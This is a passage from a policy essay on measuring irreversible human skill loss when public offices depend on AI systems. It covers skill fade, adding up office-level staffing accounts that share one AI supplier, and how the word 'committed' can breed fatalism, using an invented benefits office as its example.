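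The benefits office could run this comparison itself after a few years, because some of its assessors will have used the system for much longer than others. It would have to test them all on the same claims without the system. With 139 assessors the results would be rough, but they might show whether skill fades gradually or drops suddenly. Until then, the office should publish the head count with medium confidence and leave skill fade out of the main figure, stating that the true loss is probably larger. The IPCC similarly leaves ice-cliff collapse out of its likely ranges.

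If skill fades quickly, regular practice would matter more than recruitment. In Park and colleagues' simulations, requiring people to do 20 per cent of their tasks without AI leaves them with 92 per cent more capability than the baseline. The size of that effect depends on the same unmeasured rates.

### Adding accounts together

Suppose ten offices like the invented one each publish an account. At year 10 they have 1,023 qualified staff between them and need 1,200, so the obvious total is a shortage of 177.

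That total is the actual shortage only if all ten offices lose their AI systems at once. If one office loses its system, it needs 18 more assessors, and the other nine can cover the gap by lending two each. If all ten rent the system from the same supplier and it fails everywhere, nobody has assessors to lend, and the shortage is 177. Separate accounts for each office would show the same ten figures in both cases.

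Shared reserves make the problem worse, because several offices may count on the same help. The SSA has federal staff who process claims for states that fall behind. These staff handled less than 1 per cent of disability claims between 2012 and 2015, and their share peaked at 4.8 per cent in 2025. Each invented office lacks 15 per cent of the staff it needs, so a reserve of that size could cover the shortfall in a few offices but not in all of them. Some state directors also told the Social Security Advisory Board that the federal staff needed considerable training and supervision from the states they were helping.

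The sum of the accounts can also overstate the loss. If half of the people who leave one office take the same job in another, ten accounts together record 200 leavers in the first year while the whole system loses 100.

Carbon dioxide emissions from different power stations can simply be added together. Assessors in ten offices can also be added, with some care, but assessors and radiologists cannot, because neither could do the other's work. A figure for a whole country would have to combine hundreds of such groups and allow for connections between them. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* predicts that when separate systems act more often and depend on one another, the risk of an irreversible loss grows faster than their individual error rates would suggest.

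A society-wide total therefore looks out of reach for now. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) concludes that gradual disempowerment still lacks a clear formal definition even within military AI. It repeats the research priorities from Kulveit and colleagues (2025), including finding the tipping points and telling helpful uses of AI from harmful displacement. A more realistic goal is one account for each profession in each country, which would count every qualified person once and note which offices share a supplier.

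### Whether the word "committed" breeds resignation

People may stop trying to prevent something if they hear that it is already committed. This has happened with climate change. In *Irreversible Does Not Mean Unavoidable*, Matthews and Solomon (2013) complained that readers misread the further warming expected at a constant concentration of carbon dioxide as inevitable, however fast emissions fell. Readers also took the finding that past warming would last at least 1,000 years to mean that future warming was unavoidable.

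Both misreadings had political uses. Climate Central (2013) reported that policymakers had repeatedly cited a 2010 report on irreversibility, which Matthews and Solomon helped write, to justify delays in cutting emissions. Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts common errors about climate change, warns that the mistake can lead to fatalism, and attributes the inertia to "the human economy" rather than to the physics. These complaints come from people who had seen the argument used, and they do not measure how many others it persuaded.

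The risk is greater for AI, because almost all of the commitment depends on choices that people can still change. A supplier that wants to keep its customers would have an incentive to quote the 98 lost assessors as proof that going back is hopeless. The managers can make this harder by labelling the figure "loss if training stays cut" and printing next to it the loss after an immediate reversal, which is zero. If the reversal is delayed by five years, that second figure rises to 17.
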